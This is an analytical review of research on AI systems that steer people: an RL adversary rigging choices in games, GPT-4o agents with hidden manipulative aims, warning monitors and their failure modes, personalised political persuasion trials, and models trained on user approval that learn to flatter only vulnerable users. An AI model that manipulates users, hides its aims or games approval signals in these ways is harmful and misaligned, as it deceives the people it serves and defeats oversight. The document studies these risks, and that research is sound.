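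A critic could reply that the designers' objective was benign and that they mistook this for a property of their technique. The same inference that timed an offer of help could have timed a sales pitch, and HAM-ANS and PRACMA had already shown researchers something similar. This criticism is partly unfair. Horvitz's 1999 rule for acting specifies the expected value "for the user", so the beneficiary is explicit and a reader can see what would happen if someone else's utilities replaced the user's. The objective was also only one of the things that kept Lumière harmless, since replacing only the user's utilities with a seller's would have made it an annoying help window.

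More seriously, the designers did not present the other conditions as protections. Horvitz and colleagues do not mention that the system never planned ahead, and they describe learning from logs only as ongoing work. A later developer would find no warning in their paper that planning ahead or learning from users' responses might make the system more dangerous. Office 97 omitted even the user's threshold, which had been in the prototype and had an obvious purpose.

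## Experiments with systems told to steer people

Lumière did not plan ahead or learn from how people responded to it, which helped keep it harmless. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a system that does both. It predicts how people will react to rewards and signals, then arranges a long series of them to get people to make the choices the researchers picked beforehand. PRACMA's builders reported no trial with car buyers, but Dezfouli and colleagues tested their system on 660 people, who played simple games for small sums.

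### A simulated person to practise on

In the first stage, the researchers train a neural network to predict what people do in a game that nobody has rigged. They call this network the learner model. After each turn it takes in the person's last action, the reward that followed and what is now on the screen, and updates its internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises the game so far. From that state it computes a probability for each action the person could take next. Training reduces the loss:

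loss = −Σ log P(the action the person took)

The sum runs over every turn of every player. A prediction that gave the actual choice a probability of 0.7 adds 0.36 to the loss, and one that gave it 0.1 adds 2.3. The network therefore lowers its loss by giving high probabilities to the choices players make.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the learner model and train another system, the adversary, against it. On each turn, the adversary typically reads the learner model's internal state and decides what the simulated person will see or earn. It scores when the simulated person does what the researchers want. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and favouring those that lead to the highest total score over the whole game, so it can learn to give up points early to gain more later. The training took hundreds of thousands of steps, too many to run with real people.

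When new people play, the learner model tracks their actions, and the adversary uses the model's internal state to choose what happens next. PRACMA's seller also rehearsed on a simulated buyer, but its builders designed that buyer's reasoning themselves, whereas the learner model learns entirely from data.

The learner model is a user model, but not an explicitly Bayesian one. It gives probabilities for actions, but it has no variable for a goal or a need and no step that applies Bayes' rule. Its internal state is like a posterior in that it carries forward information from the person's past that helps predict their next move, but nobody specified what its numbers represent. The networks were also tiny, with ten units for the first game with people, eight for the second and three for the third (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*).

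### Three games

| Game | People behind the learner model | New players | Target behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | Choosing one particular square | 70% of choices |
| Press a key or hold back | 770 | 139 | Making mistakes | 11.7 mistakes, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, selfish version | 232 | 209 | Investments that earn the adversary the most | Significantly higher earnings than random repayments |
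| Trust game, fair version | 232 | 155 | Equal earnings for both players | Significantly smaller gap than random repayments |

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face whenever a choice earned them a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square in total, so it could not simply make one of them better. People still chose the target square 70 per cent of the time. The researchers compare this with a calculated baseline of 50 per cent, which equal rewards might naively suggest, rather than with a control group.

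The adversary did this by timing the rewards. In simulations, it placed both squares' rewards on turns when the person would probably choose the target square. For example, with invented numbers, if people had an 80 per cent chance of choosing the target square on each of those turns, they would collect about 20 of its 25 rewards and only about 5 of the other square's 25. One simulated player tended to go back to the target square straight after trying the other one and getting nothing. The adversary put a reward on the other square on the turn when the player went back, so the player missed it.

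The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each option from the rewards it gets. Simulated people made the target choice 58.1 per cent of the time against this adversary, compared with 76.4 per cent against the adversary trained on a model of people. Measured from 50 per cent, the wrong user model produced less than a third of the effect. This is unusually direct evidence of how much an accurate user model can add to steering, although it comes from simulation.

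In the second game, the adversary had no information about the person playing and could change only the order of the signals. People saw 350 signals and had to press the space bar for the common one, which made up 90 per cent, and hold back for the rare one. The adversary moved more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but kept some spread out because a cluster would have made people more careful. Players made about 23 per cent more mistakes than with a random order. The analysis included only people who made fewer than 32 mistakes, so the result does not cover the least careful players.

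In the third game, the person was an investor who received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could hand any part of them to a trustee, played by the adversary. The amount handed over tripled, and the trustee decided how much to return. The researchers used one learner model to train two adversaries, one to maximise its own earnings and one to make the two players' totals equal. The earnings-maximising adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

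The fair adversary also began with generous repayments, but it built up trust until people invested enough for an equal split, while the selfish one built up trust to exploit it. If someone invests 4 units, they keep 16 and the trustee has at most 12, so the earnings are unequal whatever the trustee does. If they invest 10, the trustee receives 30 and can return a third, which leaves both players with 20.

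This is an experimental version of the spreadsheet example, with one user model and two objectives. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that their method can serve cooperative as well as hostile ends. But even the fair adversary did not maximise the investor's utility, because the researchers had chosen equality as its target.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

The adversaries in these games could set only rewards, repayments and the order of signals, but a chatbot can argue, reassure and make things up. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people talked to versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Half discussed purchases and half discussed emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. In each of three scenarios, they rated four options from 1 to 10, talked to the chatbot for at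 least ten turns, and rated the options again.

The researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be harmful. In one scenario, the user wanted a fitness tracker for at most $150. The best option cost $140 and had 6,500 reviews. The hidden target was a $130 tracker with no reviews, which people could only pre-order from the seller's own website.

The researchers told a neutral agent to help the user find the most suitable option. They told a manipulative agent to steer the user away from the best option while appearing neutral, and they offered it 100 points in the prompt if the user ended up preferring the hidden target, 50 for another harmful option and 0 for the best one. These points are a utility function in plain English, but they appeared only in GPT-4o's prompt and the researchers did not train the model on them. A third agent had the same aim as the manipulative one,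 plus a list of psychological tactics such as flattery, urgency and guilt.

| What happened to people's preferences | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

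The paper's abstract gives higher figures for purchases than the table does, 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent for the agent with a hidden aim. The table uses the detailed results, where the categories add up to 100 per cent. The hidden aim had a large effect in both sets of figures. The category of moves to a harmful option is broad, though, because it includes moves from one harmful option to another.

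"Harmful" is also a matter of judgment in the emotional scenarios. In the one about the friend, the hidden target was to confront the friend and say how you really feel. The researchers class this as venting and cite research linking it to worse mental health, but many sensible people would give the same advice. The purchase scenarios are clearer, since an unreviewed product from an unknown seller is a bad choice for almost anyone.

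Most people did not object to the manipulative agents. Among those who discussed purchases, 86.8 per cent found the agent with the hidden aim helpful, and 13.2 per cent mentioned a possible ulterior motive. Of those whose agent had the list of tactics, 28.9 per cent mentioned such a motive, but with 38 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten suspected either manipulative agent.

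### The aim or the profile?

All three agents also received the user's scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). The manipulative agents moved many more people to harmful options because they had a hidden aim and instructions to pursue it covertly. The profile alone cannot explain the difference, since the neutral agent had it too.

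The third agent's prompt also told it to begin each turn by analysing the vulnerabilities of the user's personality. Telling the model to exploit the profile in this way had no measurable effect on people's decisions beyond that of giving it the aim alone. Sabour and colleagues describe both agents as reasoning about vulnerabilities, but the prompts they published contain that instruction only for the third.

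User models may still matter for this kind of steering. No group in the trial talked to an agent with a hidden aim and no profile, so it is unknown how much the personality scores contributed to the manipulative agent's success. The profile was also limited to the results of a ten-question test, and none of the five traits significantly predicted who moved towards harmful options. Knowing a person's self-esteem might have helped the agent more, since people with lower self-esteem made worse decisions about purchases.

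In a 2026 follow-up, Smith and colleagues, who built DISARM, tested an agent that had a hidden aim but no personal data about the user. They adapted it from an experiment by Shen and colleagues, which had found that agents with hidden incentives could change people's beliefs during ordinary requests for advice. The new agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and was told to push people towards a harmful belief on a topic each person had picked. The 250 people who talked to it without any protection moved an average of 15.3 points towards that belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

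This is a variation on the earlier trials, and 15.3 points is probably an overestimate of the agent's effect because Smith and colleagues had no neutral agent for comparison. They also offered people the topics on which their belief and confidence ratings were lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time. Still, a model with no profile seems able to shift people's views, perhaps because it learns enough about them from what they type. Separate experiments test whether personal data would make it more persuasive.

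### A dog that barks at dark patterns

Noticing steering does not always protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that the sponsored promotion was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the promotion's effect. In another experiment it cites, people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted option.

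Their own defence is a separate program that monitors a conversation as it happens. An animated dog beside the chat barks when a classifier detects a dark pattern, a tactic that exploits people's habits of judgment against their interests. The classifier looks for flattery, favouritism towards a brand, claims to have human feelings or memories, topics the chatbot slips in unasked, and harmful advice.

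In one experiment, 150 people in the United States, in five groups of 30, used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then research a presentation about social media. The researchers scripted ten dark patterns at fixed points in the conversations, each followed by a choice. In one pattern, the chatbot described a hotel warmly and a nearby hotel in a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had lower ratings.

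| Protection | Share of choices that followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing an example of one | 59.3% |
| A warning at the time, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| A warning at the time, which people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. The researchers had predicted that the written answer would work best, because making people stop and think had reduced reliance on AI in some earlier experiments with single decisions. They suggested, but did not test, that writing a reply used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message. Because the groups were so small, the briefings may also have had effects that the experiment could not confirm.

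The hotel choice is the most convincing result. Half the unprotected group picked the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who could dismiss the warnings. Most of the other choices were whether to accept a suggestion, and a suggestion that follows a compliment may still be good. Some of the 18-point drop could therefore come from people refusing sound advice because a warning had flagged it.

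False alarms make this more likely. In the group with dismissable warnings, the classifier missed about one of the ten scripted dark patterns and gave about four warnings where the script had none, so roughly a third of its warnings were false when judged against the script. But the script is an imperfect standard. When two of the researchers checked a sample, each confirmed a dark pattern in only 88 per cent of the turns where the script called for one.

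Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a monitor like theirs, which reframes another system's output while someone is reading it, is "a second layer of persuasion". Its dismissable warnings changed what people chose without making them report any more manipulation, and 80 per cent of all participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves. A shop could supply a monitor that warned only about rival products, and its customers might change their choices without knowing why. The researchers therefore want independent auditors to check the monitor as well as the chatbot.

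They also worry that a program monitoring many conversations could reveal who is easiest to steer, because people who trusted AI more followed the chatbot more often and reported less manipulation. The researchers therefore want the classifier to run on the user's own device, although their prototype ran on a server they controlled. Trust accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in compliance, but a monitor would not need to estimate trust, because its data would show directly who gives in to which tactic. A program meant to protect users would then be collecting the data that a manipulative operator would most want for a user model.

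### Naming the tactic and the motive

DISARM gives people much more information. After the agent's third reply, a notice warns them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply shows whether it applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting them, and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counts the tactics and incentives used so far.

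The 238 people who had these disclosures moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 for those without, a reduction Smith and colleagues give as 78 per cent. Both groups chose their topics in the same way, so any natural rise in low ratings should cancel out when they are compared. On a seven-point scale, people with the disclosures rated their trust in the agent's intentions at 3.5, against 5.0 for the others. Their intention to act on its advice fell by less than their opinion of its ethics did.

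The tags were accurate because the researchers had instructed the agent to choose its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. They had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance. So disclosure achieved 78 per cent when the manipulating agent itself supplied the evidence, which a dishonest operator would not do.

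AI Watchdog's classifier did much better, but on an easier task. Its chatbot followed scripted instructions that closely matched the definitions in the classifier's prompt, and the human coders agreed about 91 per cent of the time on whether a dark pattern was present. Smith and colleagues had made their agent subtler after early users saw through it, and real operators who wanted to steer people would have the same reason to do so.

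Some of DISARM's effect may also come from participants responding as they think the researchers expect. A notice that a chatbot could be manipulative gives them a strong hint of what that is, and people who want to look alert may leave their ratings unchanged. The study also did not test DISARM on an honest agent, so it does not show whether wrong tags would turn people against good advice.

### Small stakes and short conversations

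In Dezfouli and colleagues' games, people earned 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each smiley face or unit. The stakes were not trivial in the trust game, where someone who never invested would have earned another $2. Sabour and colleagues paid people the same whether they chose well or badly, and the purchases were hypothetical. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people did not have to stay in the hotel they chose. People choosing for an imaginary customer have little reason to check an adviser's claims, so these experiments may overstate how easily a chatbot could talk someone out of a good decision with their own money. They also required people to keep talking for a minimum number of turns, whereas a suspicious user at home can close the window.

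Other differences point the other way. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, who may be more vulnerable to bad advice about their feelings. Each conversation was short, and the agents had little or no history with the person. An assistant that someone has used for a year would know more about them, and they would probably trust it more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79 per cent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after talking to it for twenty minutes. This suggests that people act on chatbots' advice outside the laboratory, though it does not show that they would follow harmful advice as readily.

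The laboratory results probably apply best to quick, low-stakes, unfamiliar decisions like those in the experiments. Choosing a hotel or a gadget from a chatbot's list is close to what participants did. The results are a poorer guide to large decisions, which give people time to ask someone else. They are also a poorer guide to slow changes in belief, because the researchers measured people's views within minutes of the conversation.

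### Whose aim, and who could see it

The systems inferred different things. The learner model estimated the next action from the game so far. Sabour and colleagues gave their agents a personality profile, so the agents did not have to infer one, while DISARM's agent had only the conversation to infer from. The researchers set every target, as an operator would, but a deployed model can also acquire such an aim in training.

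All of these systems had to change people to succeed, because their scores or instructions were about what people chose or believed at the end. The selfish trustee also raised people's trust in the early rounds so that it could keep more of their money later.

Players in the two-square game saw only true information, because the adversary set the rewards before each choice and the game delivered them as set. But players could not see that the adversary had timed the rewards to their habits. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment learned about the hidden aims only in the explanation afterward.

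Only DISARM's users could see the agent's objective while they were talking to it. They had no setting to change it, though, so they could only argue or refuse. Two fifths of their 1,927 messages showed no resistance, and they ordered the agent to stop manipulating them in only eight.

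## Does personal data make a language model more persuasive?

Sabour and colleagues gave all their chatbots a personality profile of each user, so their trial could not show how much the profile helped the manipulative ones. To measure that, researchers have the same language model argue for the same position with two groups of people, and supply it with facts about each person in only one group. Chance decides who goes into which group, so a reliable difference in how far opinions move must come from the facts:

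effect of personalisation = average opinion after an argument with the facts − average opinion after an argument without them

Many experiments also have a control group that hears no argument. Comparison with this group shows how persuasive the model is overall. This is separate from the effect of personal data, since a model can be very persuasive whether or not it knows anything about the people it is addressing.

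Personal data makes a persuader more effective only when people differ in what persuades them and the data reveals how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persuader can use argument A or argument B. Half of all people move 10 points towards its position if they hear A and 4 if they hear B, and the other half do the reverse. A persuader that knows nothing about its listeners moves them 7 points on average, and one that always picks the right argument moves them 10, so a perfect user model adds 3 points. If everyone responded to the arguments in the same way, it would add nothing.

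### Ads for extraverts

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with 1,788 people across seven small studies. The researchers gave ChatGPT, or an earlier OpenAI model, prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". People rated the results and took a personality test. In the first studies, extraverts tended to prefer the ad for extraverts to the one for introverts, and people who scored high on openness preferred the ad for open-minded people. Agreeableness made no difference. In one study, telling some people that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities did not significantly weaken the effect.

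These studies compared ads that matched a person's personality with ads that did not. An ad for reserved and quiet people might put extraverts off, so a matched ad could get higher ratings without being any better than a generic one. Only the last study included generic ads. The researchers invited back people whose personalities they had tested six to nine months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each person an ad based on their most extreme trait. Among the 297 people who took part, those who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic ad, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For a pair of sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was statistically significant.

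Participants did not have to buy the trip or the sneakers. Matz and colleagues suggest that ads for a trip can be tailored more, since they can feature either museums or nightclubs. They also considered using each person's whole profile, but when given one, ChatGPT wrote one sentence for each trait and strung the sentences together.

People also seem to find political ads more persuasive when the ads match their personality. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 440 people and then another 804 rated ten ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. A language model had scored how much each ad would appeal to open-minded people, and participants tended to find an ad more persuasive when its score matched their own openness. But people can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their minds.

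### When a generic message does better

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured opinions instead of ratings. GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some people received a message tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as age, education and political affiliation. Others received one tailored to incorrect facts, or one with no tailoring. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people's opinions, compared with a control group.

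| Issue | Correct facts | No facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The average difference between messages tailored to correct personal facts and generic messages could be due to chance. On China and NATO, though, the tailored messages did significantly worse. Messages tailored to nine facts did no better than messages tailored to one.

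An ideal persuader would never do worse with more information, because it could always ignore it. GPT-4 must therefore have used the facts badly. Suppose that the persuader in the example above also has an argument C, which moves everyone 9 points. Without any facts, it would use C. If it uses someone's age and party to choose between A and B, and chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time, it moves people only 7.6 points on average. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on the audience, and that GPT-4 may misjudge what a particular group believes or reduce the group to its most typical opinion.

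Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personalised ads, warned against treating this result as proof that personalisation fails. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, and repeated that better models or other methods might find an advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reported two more studies, on controversial political issues in the United States, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

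### A debate study and its correction

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personalisation in ten-minute debates. They recruited 900 people in the United States, assigned each a side on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and matched them with GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing.

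They measured success by the odds that a person would agree more with the opponent's side afterwards. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Compared with debating a human who had no personal data, the odds changed as follows:

- GPT-4 with the six facts: 81.2 per cent higher
- GPT-4 without them: 21.9 per cent higher
- a human with the six facts: 15.7 per cent lower

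Only the result for GPT-4 with the facts was statistically significant. But the 81.2 per cent increase in the odds combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219, the odds ratio for GPT-4 without the facts, gives 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by about 49 per cent.

The paper originally described this difference as significant. In September 2026, an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) replaced that statement because of a calculation error. The corrected 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, so the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to more than doubling the odds. With only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the experiment was too small to determine whether personal data helped. It still supports the claim that GPT-4 with personal data was more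 persuasive than the human debaters, but it no longer shows that the personal data was the reason.

If the personal data did help, it probably affected what GPT-4 talked about. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without the data, and they suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had the data. PRACMA's seller similarly used its model of the buyer to choose which facts to mention.

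### Under half a point among 77,000 people

The largest test is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in three experiments that used 19 language models and covered 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the experiment, and most discussed it with a model trying to change their minds.

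The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. First, they added the person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's prompt. Second, they fine-tuned models (trained them further) on successful conversations, about half of which included personal data. For this method they added nine more facts, such as age, party and how much the person trusted AI. Third, they used a reward model, a separate program that predicts how much each possible reply will change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. In the personalised version, the reward model also saw the personal data. This is similar to how PRACMA predicted a buyer's reaction to each remark, except that the reward model learned from 56,283 real conversations.

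Personal data added an average of 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Other changes to the models did much more:

| Change | Points of opinion change gained |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 (estimated) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
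| Using a reward model to choose the replies of open-source models | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The reward model added only 0.63 points to commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike. The average conversation in the experiments moved people 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for at most about a twentieth of the effect.

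The number of checkable claims a model made best explained its success. Each extra claim went with a further 0.3 points, so the personal data added about as much as one or two more claims. The claims did not have to be true. The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Lying did not seem to help in itself, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

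The 0.43 points measure what the supplied data added, which is less than the effect of all the information a model has about a person. Like Smith and colleagues' agent, which had no profile, a chatbot without the data can still infer things about people from what they type. So the chatbot probably also modeled the users in the group without personal data.

### Out-persuading experts with volume

More recent models can beat very good human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint that has since been revised, reports 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a chat about something else, members of the public moved people 4.7 points on political issues, professional fundraisers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 points after extra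 coaching, which included practising against the AI. In the experiments with the debaters, the AI moved people almost 14 points.

The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information and do not describe giving them any facts about the listener. They attribute the AI's advantage to how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters. Attention to the individual did not help the humans either. Conversations in which they relied mostly on stories, the other person's values or reflective listening were no more persuasive than those in which they relied on facts.

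Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why the number of claims matters so much. One explanation they consider is that someone who hears more claims is more likely to hear one that persuades them. In the example with two arguments, a persuader with room for both A and B does not need to know which one the listener prefers. If this is right, making more claims partly substitutes for a user model, and personal data helps a persuader most when there is little room, as when a company sends a one-line notification.

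There is little evidence for that idea. The idea would fit the debate study, where GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage and the estimated benefit of personal data was large but uncertain. It fits the single messages on political issues less well, because those messages were also short and the generic ones did better.

### Why the trials disagree

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, personalisation increased persuasion by about 3 percentage points in some studies and had a small effect or none in others. The results differ partly because the studies used different comparisons. A message that fits someone will look more persuasive when compared with one that doesn't fit them than with a good generic message. The studies also measured different things.

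Ratings are the measure most sensitive to personalization. In the pre-registered study by Matz and colleagues, each person saw one version of an ad and one version of a political speech. People gave higher ratings to versions that matched them, but they were not willing to pay or donate significantly more. A chatbot's manner can have a similar effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites recent experiments in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

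*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donations in response to charity appeals written by language models. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals with false personalisation did worse than both in each study, perhaps because a message obviously meant for somebody else seems less relevant than one meant for everybody. An operator with an inaccurate user model may therefore do better to send generic appeals.

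Chance explains some of the disagreement too. To have an 80 per cent probability of detecting an effect, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each group:

16 × (spread of opinions ÷ size of effect)²

If the standard deviation of people's attitudes, after adjusting for their prior views, is 20 points, a trial needs about 700 people per group to detect an effect of 3 points and about 35,000 to detect one of 0.43 points. Most of these trials were far too small to detect an effect as small as the one the largest trial reported. A small trial that finds a significant effect will tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large difference could have reached significance.

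Pooling the studies does not yet help much in answering this question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented personalisation. It also notes that most research in the field uses simplified, one-off situations, such as rating a single message.

### Facts about a group and records of a person

Most of the trials gave the model facts that a stranger might guess or a form might ask for. Bayes' rule shows why such facts could help little even if people differ a lot in what persuades them. Suppose that the better of two arguments moves a person 10 points and the other moves them 4. Argument A is the better one for 55 per cent of older people and 45 per cent of younger people, and the two groups are the same size. Learning that someone is older raises the probability that A is better for them from 0.5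 to 0.55. Using A then moves them an expected 10 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.45 = 7.3 points, which is 0.3 more than without knowing their age.

Suppose the persuader has a record of how this person reacted to five earlier appeals, and each reaction was twice as likely to come from someone who prefers A as from someone who doesn't. If the reactions are independent, the odds in favour of A are 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and the probability is 0.97. The persuader can expect to move the person 9.8 points, 2.8 more than without the record.

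Real records might be much less useful than this. People who respond to a story about taxes may want statistics about vaccines, so each reaction is only weak evidence about the next. The model also has to use the record well, and ChatGPT could not combine even a few personality traits into a convincing ad. In the largest trial, the model sometimes had the person's own explanation of their view on the issue under discussion, which ought to be more useful than their age. The gain was still under a point.

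Repeated contact is the other big difference between these trials and ordinary use. When the 2026 team contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A company whose assistant people use every day could try to persuade them over many conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effect or add to it. The people in their experiments were also talking to strangers. Messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already knows, and it is unclear whether an assistant that remembers a person would gain the same advantage.

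### What remains of the dual-use argument

In a single conversation, a chatbot that argues well and at length will persuade people nearly as much without knowing demographic facts such as their age or party. A law that only kept such facts from political chatbots would therefore prevent very little persuasion. The simplest form of the dual-use argument implies that personal data will make a chatbot much more persuasive, which looks wrong for demographic facts and a single conversation.

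But the trials tested only whether a user model helps a language model adjust what it says to someone who is already listening. The researchers chose the topic and the time, and they paid people to take part. An operator can also use a user model to decide when to contact people and what to raise, as LinkedIn's notification system and PRACMA did, or to decide whom to leave alone. In the two-square game, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered players through the timing of rewards alone. An experiment that fixes the topic and the timing cannot measure these effects.

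The effects may still be small. Live tests of notification systems found gains of a few per cent at most, although they compared each new system with one already in use rather than one that had no data about the user. To find out what a long record adds, researchers would have to give some people an assistant with months of their history and others the same assistant with no history, then compare what they buy, sign or donate. Until then, the evidence does not support claims that a chatbot with detailed data about someone can talk them into almost anything, or assurances that personalisation is harmless.

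The most valuable data for persuasion may come from other people's conversations. The reward model, which learned from such conversations, added five times as much persuasiveness to open-source models as personal data did on average. The UK's AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 experiments, does not allow researchers to share most of the transcripts. This is partly because they contain personal data, and partly because someone who had both the transcripts and the records of how much each person's views changed could train a more persuasive model.

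## Language models that learn to steer from user approval

In the persuasion trials, researchers told each model what to persuade people of. A language model can also learn to steer people without being told to, if its developer trains it on a signal that steering happens to raise, such as user approval.

### Why developers train on approval

Developers usually train a chatbot on the judgments of paid annotators, who compare replies and pick the better one. Users also judge replies by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why companies might want to train on these clicks directly. The clicks cost nothing, so training can continue after release. Satisfied users use the product more, and a model trained on their reactions can adapt to each person's tastes.

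During training, users talk to the current model, and the developer collects the conversations they liked or disliked most. An algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones users liked and less likely to produce replies like the ones they disliked. Users talk to the new model, and the cycle repeats. Nobody in this cycle checks whether a reply was good for the user who approved it.

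A model can also learn to fool paid annotators, but it normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn a trick that works on one kind of person and use it only on people of that kind, as Williams and colleagues point out.

### A vulnerable 2 per cent

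Suppose that honest answers win approval 60 per cent of the time from everyone. Flattery wins it only 50 per cent of the time from most people, who notice it and dislike it, but 95 per cent of the time from a vulnerable 2 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Approval from most users (98%) | Approval from vulnerable users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
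| Flatters everyone | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.509 |
| Flatters only the vulnerable | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.607 |

Flattering everyone scores 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.509, which is lower than the 0.600 for honesty, so a system that cannot tell users apart stays honest. A system with a user model that identifies the vulnerable users can flatter only them and score 0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.607. A developer who noticed the average rise from 0.600 to 0.607 would probably take it as a small improvement.

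A real system has to guess who is vulnerable. If a user is vulnerable with probability v, flattery has an expected approval of 0.50 + 0.45v, which is higher than honesty's when v is above 0.22. This is the same kind of threshold as in LookOut, with approval in place of the user's utility. Since only 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, flattery has the higher expected approval only when the system has evidence that is more than 14 times as common among vulnerable users as among others.

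A system with an imperfect user model can steer more ordinary users than vulnerable ones. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and that 80 per cent of vulnerable users and 2 per cent of other users ask for permission to do something they know is unwise. Someone who asks then has a 45 per cent probability of being vulnerable, so the system flatters everyone who asks. It would flatter 16 vulnerable users and about 20 others.

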